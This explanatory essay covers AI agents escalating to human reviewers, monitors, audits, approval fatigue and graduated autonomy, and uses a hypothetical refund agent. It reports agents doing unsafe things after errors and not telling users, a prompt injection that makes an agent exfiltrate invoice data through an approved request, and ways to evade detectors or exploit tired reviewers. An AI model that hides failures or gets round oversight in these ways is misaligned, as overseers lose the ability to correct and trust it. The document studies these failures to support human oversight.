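To find out how much better an agent could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two helpers directly on the levels with the moved coin. Each helper decided at every moment whether the agent or the expert should act. This would be impossible in practice, because nobody can train on situations that haven't come up yet. Both helpers did far better than every other method, but they asked at different times:

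| What the helper could use | Asked when the coin was visible | Asked when it wasn't |
|---|---|---|
| The game's image | 11.4% of the time | 0% |
| The agent's internal representation | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The first helper asked about the coin. The second asked near ledges, where coins often were and where the expert could show the agent how far to jump. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal representation doesn't include the coin. The agent could succeed in training without identifying a coin, so it didn't need to learn how.

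This diagnosis is plausible, but it is inferred from when the second helper asked. Trying to recover the coin's position from the agent's internal numbers would have tested it more directly. The diagnosis also can't explain why the detector that used the game's images did so badly, since the coin was in those images. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the coin takes up too few pixels compared with the backgrounds and monsters, which vary a lot anyway. So a detector can also fail when it has all the information, if it has no way to distinguish important differences from unimportant ones.

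### Nineteen environments

CoinRun could have been a special case, so *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods on YRC-Bench, a new benchmark of 19 environments: 3 grid mazes, 11 video games and 5 tasks for a simulated robot arm. At every step, an agent decides whether to act or hand control to an expert it never worked with in training. Its score is the reward it earns minus a penalty for each step of help.

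No method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments, and asking at random again did surprisingly well. Confidence signals beat Deep SVDD in 10 environments, whereas Deep SVDD did better in the CoinRun study, so a developer can't simply choose the method that did best in an earlier test.

Danesh and colleagues also found a near-optimal policy by training on the test conditions with the expert present. It did much better than these methods, with substantial improvements in 10 environments. Choosing better thresholds for the ordinary methods hardly helped, except in two games. The main weakness seems to be the form of the rule, which compares one number with a threshold and can't express anything as specific as "ask when there is a coin in the middle". Policies trained on the test conditions did better in 15 environments when they used the raw observations than when they had only the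 agent's internal information, which fits the diagnosis from CoinRun.

Both studies used small game and robot agents, with computer programs as the experts. A language model is trained on plenty of text about house fires and product recalls, so it is much less likely to lack a representation of a burning kettle. There is also little evidence so far that language models misgeneralize goals as the CoinRun agent did. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) cites only one study that reports it, and doubts that the behaviour in that study was goal misgeneralization.

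### Language models that read the clue and carry on

*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest parallel to the ignored coin. The researchers placed complete solutions where agents would come across them. In AppWorld, a set of everyday digital tasks such as managing email, they added a command described as one that "returns the complete solution to this task". OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b saw that description in 97.5% of runs but used the command in 0.5%. In command-line tasks, three models came across the solution in about 80% of runs and opened or ran it in 37% to 50%.

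Engländer and colleagues had another model read the agent's reasoning after each solution it ignored. Usually the agent either never mentioned the solution or mentioned it and moved on. No agent said it ignored a solution because it suspected a trap. In command-line runs, gpt-oss-120b used the solution 37% of the time. This rose to 53% when a message sent as it discovered the solution prompted it to consider whether anything it had seen was relevant.

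This failure differs from the one in CoinRun. The language models could read the clue and use it when prompted, but they didn't connect it to their plan. Likewise, the refund agent might be able to explain, if asked, why a burning kettle is dangerous, and still treat the message as an ordinary claim for a faulty item. One limitation of the experiment is that an agent does no harm by ignoring a shortcut and doing the work itself, so agents might ignore warnings less often.

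In Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), *When Successful Strategies Fail*, the surprise was an obstacle. They took tasks that agents could do and changed something that the usual method relied on, for example by making a folder read-only. On their main set of 140 tasks, the average success of seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. A model then judged how far each run had got in dealing with the change:

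| Model | Recognised the change | Diagnosed it | Revised its approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.6% | 78.5% | 77.5% |
| Grok-4.20 | 80.0% | 55.3% | 47.1% |

GPT-5.5 also designed the changes and did the judging, which may have favoured it. Still, the results are fairly encouraging for escalation, because an agent that recognises a problem could hand it to a person without diagnosing it, though Singh and colleagues didn't give the agents that option. Many of these changes also produce an error message, which a burning kettle doesn't. Even an error message may not make an agent stop. In *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026), agents that met harmless errors such as missing files went on to do something unsafe in 64.9% of runs, and they didn't report half of these cases to the user.

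*Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 400 synthetic healthcare cases. In some cases, information was missing, sources disagreed, or a warning sign arrived late. The models could answer, ask for clarification, decline or escalate. Even when prompted to check for such problems and told that a missed escalation was worse than an unnecessary one, the models missed between 32% and 97% of the necessary escalations.

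The models' stated confidence was little help because it was almost the same for right and wrong decisions, averaging between 83% and 95%. When Zheng and colleagues tuned a rule to escalate at low confidence, the best setting changed none of the models' decisions. The strongest model was right in 97% of the undisturbed cases but 78% of those with conflicting sources. The study has limits: one author decided what the right answers were, and the models had under 10 billion parameters, so today's leading models would presumably do much better. It still gives reason not to rely on stated confidence.

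### When one mistake ends everything

Most theory about learning assumes that an agent can make up for a mistake later. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies what happens when it can't. Sending a shop's whole customer database to a stranger is a catastrophe in this sense because nobody can undo it, while a wrong $60 refund isn't, since the shop can earn the money back.

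In their model, an action's payoff is the chance that it avoids catastrophe. Since a single catastrophe ends everything, the payoffs multiply:

chance of surviving T actions = payoff 1 × payoff 2 × … × payoff T

Suppose each action carries a 0.1% risk of failure. The average payoff per action is high, at 0.999, but the agent has only about a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) of getting through 1,000 actions without failing. For a 99% chance, the risk per action would have to be about 1 in 100,000.

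Before each action, the agent can ask a mentor, who shows what they would do. The agent never finds out how risky its own actions were, so it can learn only from the mentor's answers. Ideally, it would become almost as safe as the mentor while asking about a shrinking share of cases.

Plaut and colleagues first prove that this is impossible in general. In the worst case, an agent must either ask its mentor for help constantly or almost surely cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides possible situations into many small sections, where knowing the right action in one section doesn't help the agent find it in another. If there are far more sections than questions, the agent has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess adds a little risk, but there are so many that the chance of avoiding a catastrophe falls towards zero.

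They then prove that the agent can succeed under two main assumptions.

- **Similar cases call for similar actions.** If the mentor's action was safe in one case, it is almost as safe in a similar case. More exactly, the loss in safety is at most L × (the distance between the two cases), where L is a fixed number.
- **The mentor's policy belongs to a learnable class.** The mentor follows a rule from a known family that is simple enough to learn from examples. "Refund if the return is less than so many days old" is such a family, provided that nobody deliberately picks cases right next to the cutoff.

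The worst case in the impossibility proof meets the first assumption but not the second, so similarity alone isn't enough.

The successful agent mostly follows whichever rules best fit the mentor's past answers. It asks the mentor about a random share of cases, and about any case that is too different from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action the agent is now planning. As the number of cases grows, the share it asks about and its total extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor both approach zero.

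This can take a very long time. If n numbers describe each case and there are T cases, the agent asks at random about a share of

T^(−1/(4n+2))

With a million cases, that is 10% if one number describes each case, but 72% if ten numbers do. A customer's email takes far more than ten numbers to describe, so although the theorem shows that safe learning is possible in principle, it doesn't give the shop a practical method.

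*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also do useful work and whose actions affect which situations come next. To show why such agents need a mentor, the paper describes a choice between two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that learns only by trying things can't know which is which until it has taken one, and by then it can't undo the choice.

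### Which assumptions the refund agent would break

The similarity assumption is the most fragile. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an anomaly detector could measure the distance between cases, but their guarantee would then depend on the detector's accuracy. If the detector ignored the fire, it would place the kettle claim very close to hundreds of harmless ones, and the agent would pay without asking. Small differences can also matter a great deal. A request to send an order history to the customer's new email address might look the same whether it comes from the customer or a thief.

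The shop probably can't say what family of rules its staff follow either, because instructions like "use your judgement with upset customers" aren't as simple as a return window. The theory also assumes the mentor has one fixed policy and answers immediately, but real reviewers disagree, and a shop may change its return terms at Christmas. Finally, fraudsters choose their claims to exploit gaps. One version of the theorem allows for this kind of opponent, but only if the mentor's rule comes from an even simpler family.

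### What can catch a case the agent misses

**Fixed limits** work even if the agent notices nothing unusual. If the kettle had cost $140, the $100 limit would have brought in a person, however sure the agent was. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends human review for novel actions as well as irreversible ones. Developers can list irreversible actions in advance but not novel ones, so a rule to review novel actions only works if something recognises them as novel. Limits also miss harm from permitted actions, such as three payments of $80, and they can't make an agent warn anyone about a fire.

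A separate detector can monitor the agent without sharing its blind spots, at least if it works from the original messages rather than the agent's summary of them. Good detectors are hard to build, however. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) reports that averaging all the steps of a run and looking for unusual averages worked poorly, because one odd step barely changes the average. *TrajAD* (2026) describes a small model trained on good runs and deliberately spoiled copies of them. It found faulty steps better than general-purpose models did, but a detector trained this way may do less well on kinds of fault missing from its training data.

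Zheng and colleagues tried a simpler detector that searched for warning phrases and signs of missing or conflicting information. Combined with the models' own decisions, it cut missed escalations to between 12% and 24%, but also escalated 7% to 17% of the cases that didn't need it. They then reworded 30 trigger phrases specifically to avoid the detector's triggers. The detector had caught all the originals and, as expected, caught none of the new versions. Customers don't keep to the listed phrases either. For example, a rule that searches for "caught fire" would miss "there were flames coming out of the base".

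More varied training helps with the kinds of variation it includes. The expert in CoinRun was an agent trained with the coin in different places. Singh and colleagues found a smaller benefit for language models. After ordinary training, an 8-billion-parameter model solved 11.1% of the changed tasks. When half of its training tasks included such changes, it solved 27.6% to 29.5%, about half its success rate on unchanged tasks.

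Training an agent to notice surprises in general is harder. Engländer and colleagues tried three ways of training agents to use unexpected information, and none worked. The escalation training by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju carried over to a new subject, but it relied on telling the model its likely accuracy. The shop could add burning kettles to the agent's training only if someone had already thought of them, in which case it could also write a rule for them.

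**Random audits** are the only one of these measures that doesn't require anyone to foresee the problem or any software to detect it. A person checks randomly chosen cases, so the kettle claim is as likely to be checked as any other. The CoinRun results and the random questions in Plaut and colleagues' method both lend this some support, but in both the questions came before the action, whereas an audit usually comes after it. The shop could get some of the same protection by holding a random 2% of small refunds for approval.

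Audits are good at finding common problems and poor at finding rare ones. If a share f of cases has gone wrong and a reviewer checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^n

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) uses this kind of calculation to plan checks on whether researchers understand work that AI has done for them. If 25% of cases are bad, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding one. The same formula gives the other figures here:

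| Share of cases that went wrong | Audits needed for a 99% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 25% | 17 |
| 5% | 90 |
| 1% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 |

The shop can therefore use audits to discover that its agent is misreading delivery dates, but they would probably miss a single case involving a burning kettle. The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that the reviewer recognises each one.

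Testing each kind of claim once before launch isn't a substitute, because agents don't behave the same way every time. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), an agent caused damage in 4 of 32 runs of the same task. At that rate, a single test would miss the problem seven times out of eight, and eight tests would all miss it about a third of the time.

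## What limits the people who review and answer

Approvals, escalations and audits work only if the reviewer recognises mistakes. In an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, most people missed a mistake that was on the screen.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

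The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier, the second model that reviews an agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which gives the full breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

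The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue".

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans. Most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that people are careless. A plan also contains many choices, and people can dislike one of them without thinking it is dangerous, so attention probably explains only part of the difference.

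### How far the result carries

Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify a new default. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too wide for small biases to reverse, but several features of the test's design may have widened it.

The testers had nothing of their own to lose. A programmer whose own database was at risk might read more carefully. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which probably suited the classifier. It had missed 17% of the real overeager actions in Anthropic's earlier test, where the question was often what the user had consented to. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, built a harder test from 128 prompts in which the user's intent is clear but the target or the level of risk isn't. Automated permission systems missed some of the actions that went too far in that test, according to Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored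 Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*

The fall from 17% to 5% is also weaker evidence of fatigue than it looks. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare testers who saw it early with different testers who saw it late. Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose the timing at random. If hasty testers got through more prompts, some of the fall reflects their haste rather than fatigue.

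The earlier comparison of flagged real sessions found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of manual sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. "Serious" meant at least 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, such as deleting rows from a live database, and the gap held at every severity level. But users chose their own mode, and the sample included only flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to share data. If the pipeline flags the two kinds of session for different reasons, the percentages could differ even if both modes were equally safe.

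People do better in experiments where bad requests are common. In Yan's study, 7 of 18 requests went beyond what the user had asked for, and people who reviewed every request refused about 60% of those. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), half the requests were unsafe, and people with a plain prompt refused 45% of them. The figures aren't directly comparable because the tasks were different, but in both studies people had more reason to keep looking because they kept finding problems. The shop's reviewers are more like Anthropic's testers, because most refunds they see are fine.

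### Why attention fades

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) cites research showing that even a highly motivated person can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Bainbridge concludes that people can't monitor for unlikely faults, so an automatic alarm has to do it. But then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

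A related problem is automation complacency, in which people check an automated system too little because it usually works. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that it occurs when people are doing several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. A reviewer who answers the phone between refunds is therefore at greater risk than one who only reviews refunds. The screen can also split attention. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), eight participants described switching between an agent's written plan and its live actions, and often missing actions as a result.

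A visible failure may restore reviewers' attention, but perhaps only briefly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. Some of its code had a hidden defect that passed the checks provided, and some had a defect that made the checks fail. Participants fixed the hidden defect in 12 of 24 tasks that came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and overall participants did no better on hidden defects after a visible failure (40%) than before one (39%).

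Bainbridge's best-known point is that automation leaves people with the hardest work and less practice at it. Designers automate what they can and give operators the rest. Operators must take over when something is wrong, which takes more skill than usual, but their skills have declined from lack of use. They also lack a current picture of the system. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

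The refund agent has the same effect on the shop. It pays the simple claims, so staff see mostly disputed warranties and suspected fraud. Experienced reviewers can draw on the thousands of ordinary claims they once processed by hand, but someone hired next year won't have that experience. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. The shop could have each reviewer process ten ordinary claims a day from start to finish. At six minutes each, this would take about an hour, which the shop would have to count as part of the agent's cost.

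### Do agents push people out of the loop?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so people approve out of habit. They then get less practice at judging the work and become worse at it. If developers train the agent on those approvals, it may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which weakens review further.

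The evidence cited for a lasting loss of skill includes research linking sustained AI use to weaker critical thinking, a study that measured reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and interviews with developers who treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. These examples make the claim plausible, but none follows agent reviewers for several months to see whether their judgement declines. The evidence for inattention during a session is much stronger.

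Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people with more experience of agents were no better at fixing hidden defects. But participants fixed 28% of defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their first solutions turned out. Part of the increase may come from practice with the tasks, but it suggests that people can improve if they find out what they missed. The shop's reviewers rarely find out, because a customer who received too much money doesn't complain.

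Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the strongest objection, which is that reviewers miss errors because prompts are cryptic and logs are too long, so better prompts and logs should fix the problem without any wider change. But they argue that reading an explanation takes the same attention that is already failing, that explanations can create unjustified trust, and that no interface can make up for a very long session or an unqualified reviewer.

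They therefore also propose changes to the work itself, such as enforced breaks and rotation between tasks. Reviewers could record their own decision before seeing the agent's. For example, the shop would ask a reviewer what it owes for the coat before showing the agent's figure of $142. Another proposal is to plant known errors and see whether reviewers catch them. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. The shop could reduce that risk by telling reviewers that some claims are tests and leaving those claims out of the agent's record.

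### What to show a reviewer

Many approval prompts are hard to judge even for someone who reads them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the actions ran without a prompt, in some cases because users had turned prompts off. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could contain anything.

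Hossain and colleagues tested how much improved prompts help. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file and then ask permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request looks wrong. The three $80 refunds on one order are a similar case.

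Eighty volunteers each used one of four displays to judge twelve requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
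| The same facts, with a statement of the overall consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The consequence statement probably helped too, but this is uncertain, because the adjusted improvement over the full log was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Even with the best display, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. When the violation depended on a link across several steps, the statement made no difference, and people approved 7 of 30 requests with either display.

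A summary can also make people more confident without making them much more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 people a display that listed the requirements of a task, marked whether the agent had met each one, and linked to the evidence. When participants spotted a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the old one. But their accuracy over all answers rose only from 73% to 77%, or two more correct judgements out of 48. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, up from 3.6 with the old display.

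The new display based its tick marks on the agent's reasoning, so if that reasoning wrongly counted a requirement as met, the reviewer saw a green tick. Hossain and colleagues' statements came from a record of what the agent had done and left the verdict to the reviewer, which seems safer. The shop could use its payment records to show "this would be the third $80 refund on one order", and leave out any label from the agent, such as "policy check passed".

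The timing of reviews matters too. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), people took less time overall when they checked an agent's work at chosen points than when they checked it only at the end, and 39 of 48 preferred the earlier checks. They saved the most time when the agent had gone wrong early. Reviews can still be batched, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend for actions that form one unit of work. Three refunds on the same order are easier to judge together, but a reviewer given forty unrelated claims at the end of the day would be tempted to approve them all.

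People don't necessarily review actions more closely when they get fewer prompts. Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, in a study that took about 11 minutes on average. Seven of the actions went beyond the assistant's instructions, including reading private messages and buying an airport lounge pass.

| Who decided | Average number of prompts | Excessive actions approved when asked | Excessive actions blocked |
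|---|---|---|---|
| The person, for every action | 18.0 | 40% | 60% |
| A model, which passed doubtful actions to the person | 10.0 | 46% | 54% |
| The person's own rules, set in advance | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

People who could set rules chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. The comparison isn't entirely fair to them, because they never saw prompts for the kinds of action they had banned, and Yan recruited some of this group later without random assignment. Some approvals may also have been deliberate. For example, nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport, which could be useful even though nobody had asked for it. Eighteen prompts are also probably too few to produce the fatigue that Anthropic measured after 50.

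### When the reviewer can't judge

An attentive reviewer with a clear prompt may still lack the time or knowledge to judge the work. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

Participants usually didn't realise they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The shop therefore can't find its bad approvals by asking reviewers how sure they were. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. The extra time may reflect more careful reading, but some of it may have been spent on the repair.

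Experts take shortcuts as well. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The developers found agent-written code hard to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. They aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, so a tool shouldn't treat them as a sign that the user wants to stop being asked.

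Qualified reviewers can also disagree. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and judge 125 actions by a coding agent. The cautious reviewer called 45 of them safe and the pragmatic one 87. Real people might differ more or less than this, but whether a refund is approved could still depend on who reviews it.

The shop can deal with some of this by sending warranty disputes to someone who knows the machines and suspected fraud to someone trained to spot it. It should also give reviewers a button for "I can't judge this". If the only choices are "approve" and "reject", a reviewer who doesn't know has to guess, and the agent will treat the guess as an informed decision.

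### How many cases one person can answer

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 refunds a day and escalates 8% of them. At six minutes each, those 80 cases fill one reviewer's eight-hour day, with no breaks. If the agent escalates 16%, 80 cases a day go unanswered. After five days, 400 customers are waiting, and the reviewer would need another five days to clear the queue even if no new cases arrived.

Even 8% is too many in practice, because cases don't arrive at even intervals. In a standard model of queues, where arrivals are random and review times vary randomly around six minutes, the average wait before a review begins is

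6 minutes × u ÷ (1 − u)

where u is the share of the reviewer's time that the cases take up. The wait is 24 minutes when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, 54 minutes at 90% and nearly two hours at 95%. As u approaches 100%, the wait grows without limit. To keep the average wait under half an hour, the shop could escalate only about 6.5% of its refunds to one person.

Reviewers can also keep up by spending three minutes on each case instead of six. The queue would then look healthy, but the reviews would probably be worse.

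If the agent follows the earlier cost rule correctly, every escalated case has an expected loss greater than the $5 that an answer costs, so hiring a second reviewer to handle the excess pays for itself as long as answers still cost $5. If the shop can't hire anyone, the reviewer should take the 80 cases with the largest expected loss. If the smallest of those losses is $9, a question effectively costs $9, because it displaces another question worth that much. For a mistake that costs $50, the escalation threshold then falls from 0.9 to 1 − 9/50 = 0.82. Refunds above $100 must still wait for a person, because the agent may not pay them alone.

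Turan's simulation suggests that too many escalations can make a system less safe. The simulated reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a certain number of cases, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further case, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 50 cases, the reviewer would be 40% reliable by the 80th. When all 125 coding actions were escalated to this reviewer, 39% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 22% when 72% of the actions were escalated.

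As Turan acknowledges, this follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. The simulation's rate of tiring is invented. Anthropic's experiment gives some evidence that real reviewers tire, but its testers caught only 17% at the start, so the simulated reviewer is far too good when fresh.

An attacker could exploit a tired reviewer. In another simulation, Turan hid one malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones. When the system escalated 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When it escalated 26%, the attack didn't work until there were about 100. A fraudster could try this on the shop by sending dozens of odd but valid claims before the false one.

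### While the agent waits

An agent can keep working while it waits for an answer. The refund agent can save the case and move on to other claims, or it can look up the delivery record, request a photograph of the damage, and draft a reply for each possible decision. It should tell the customer that a member of staff will decide, without promising a result. It shouldn't do anything that the answer could make wrong and that the shop couldn't undo, so it shouldn't pay the refund now and plan to ask for the money back later.

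When a reviewer's answer arrives, the agent should check that the case hasn't changed. If the agent asks on Monday to refund $240 and the reviewer approves it on Thursday, the customer's bank may already have reversed the charge. Hossain and colleagues' system ties each approval to the exact action the reviewer saw, and their design calls for another check if the details change.

Amazon Web Services' guidance *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* warns that without a time limit, an agent may wait forever for approval. It recommends sending the request to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe default when the limit passes. It also advises companies to monitor queue length and to give reviewers the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, the likely impact and the case history.

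A reviewer's silence should never count as approval, because it may mean only that the reviewer is ill or has 400 other cases. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a principle that several agent platforms share, under which an agent resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision. If the shop treated a day's silence as consent while the agent escalated 16% of claims, it would soon be paying about 80 claims a day that nobody had read. These would be the claims that the agent doubted or had no authority to pay. A fraudster could get a claim paid just by waiting for a busy week. If the shop logged these payments as approvals, developers might later train the agent on them.

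AWS allows some actions to proceed with only a notification to the operator, but it limits this to medium-risk actions. If a company treats unanswered requests as approvals, its high-risk actions also proceed with only a notification, even though the company never decided that they should.

Automatic refusal would also cost customers with valid claims their money just because the shop was busy. For most refunds, the best default is to keep holding the payment, pass the case to a second reviewer and tell the customer about the delay. But waiting can be dangerous. When a customer reports that a kettle caught fire, the agent should contact whoever is on duty, and the shop might let it suspend sales of that kettle in the meantime. Pausing one product for an afternoon is simple and cheap, which fits Bainbridge's recommendation of automatic shutdown for processes that are simple and cheap to stop.

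### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to monitor for anomalies, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and intervene. The Act also names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that it requires providers to enable awareness of this bias.

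The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, education and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that only handles refunds probably isn't high-risk, but one that also decides which customers can buy on credit might be.

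Knowing that checks can miss defects is unlikely to be enough for reviewers to catch them. Dissanayake and colleagues told their participants at the start that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code, but the participants still left 43 of the 71 hidden defects in place.

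## Raising and lowering autonomy on the record of corrections

After six months, the shop considers raising its refund agent's limit from $100 to $150. A reviewer has approved, changed or rejected every refund in that range, so the shop can use those decisions as evidence. The usual summary of such decisions is the correction rate, the share of reviewed outputs that a reviewer changed or rejected.

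The shop should calculate this rate separately for each kind of task. Suppose reviewers corrected 4 of 800 refunds for late parcels and 12 of 100 for warranty disputes. The agent gets about one warranty dispute in eight wrong, even though the overall rate is only 1.8%. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026), a design for companies that rely heavily on agents, therefore gives each skill its own trust level. A sales agent might assess new customers alone but only draft contract terms, even within the same call. Agents can't edit these levels, and refunds above a threshold need approval at every level. The design doesn't specify how an agent's results should raise or lower a skill's trust level.

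### The Digital Apprentice

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose rules for those moves. For each skill, the agent is in one of four tiers:

| Tier | What the agent does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Observe-only | Watches people work and produces nothing | Guides what it infers |
| Sandbox | Writes isolated drafts | Reviews every draft |
| Draft | Produces outputs meant for use | Approves each one before it has any outside effect |
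| Autonomous | Carries out the task | Steps in only for exceptions |

To leave the observe-only tier, the agent needs only a person's authorization after a set number of sessions. For later promotions, the software divides its outputs into windows of equal size and calculates a rate for each:

correction rate = outputs that needed a correction ÷ outputs in the window

The agent moves up only if it meets all of these conditions:

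1. Its correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier.
2. The rate is no higher than a fixed limit.
3. If the organisation has a validated automatic quality score, a set share of the outputs reaches the minimum score.
4. A person explicitly authorizes the promotion, and the system records it.

Suppose the shop uses windows of 200 refunds and a 2% limit on the correction rate. Reviewers correct 12 refunds in the first window, then 9, 5 and 3. The rate has fallen from 6% to 1.5%, so the head of customer service may promote the agent. The software automatically demotes it if the rate rises above a second limit or the inputs look too unfamiliar. To regain its autonomy, the agent must meet all the conditions again.

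An agent with no corrections in either window fails the first condition, because zero isn't lower than zero. The shop could fix that by waiving the condition for agents already well below the limit.

A more serious problem appears after the agent is promoted, when people stop reading most of its outputs. If staff read 10 of 200 refunds and correct one, the correction rate is 0.5% of all refunds but 10% of those staff read. The shop should divide corrections by the number of refunds read, or the agent's record will improve simply because staff are reading fewer refunds.

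Weber and Taneja haven't tested the promotion rules. In their pilot, one model answered 40 to 60 prompts per condition using material on a professional's methods, and another model scored the answers on six qualities. The average score was 0.717 with plain document retrieval and 0.957 after the system organised the material into a guide to the professional's methods and style. The score fell to 0.930 when the prompts moved to a new topic, and it returned to 0.957 when the system generated answers in a different way. This is some evidence that software can detect and repair a drop in quality. But no agent changed tier, no person checked the scores, and Weber and Taneja present the pilot only as an illustration.

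The correction rate also counts a clumsy sentence in an email the same as a wrong $240 payment. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI, deals with this by blocking promotion and immediately demoting the agent after any critical error. Any team member can trigger a demotion without formal approval. The framework also recommends at least three, five and eight review cycles before successive promotions.

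### Competence-aware systems

In *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020) describe an agent that learns which level of autonomy works best and plans accordingly. Its planner has a model of the task, a list of the levels people allow for each action in each situation, and a running estimate of how people will respond.

| Level | The person's part | Feedback the agent can get |
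|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | Does it by hand | None |
| Verified | Approves it first | Approval or disapproval |
| Supervised | Watches and can take over | An override, or no reaction |
| Unsupervised | Not involved | None |

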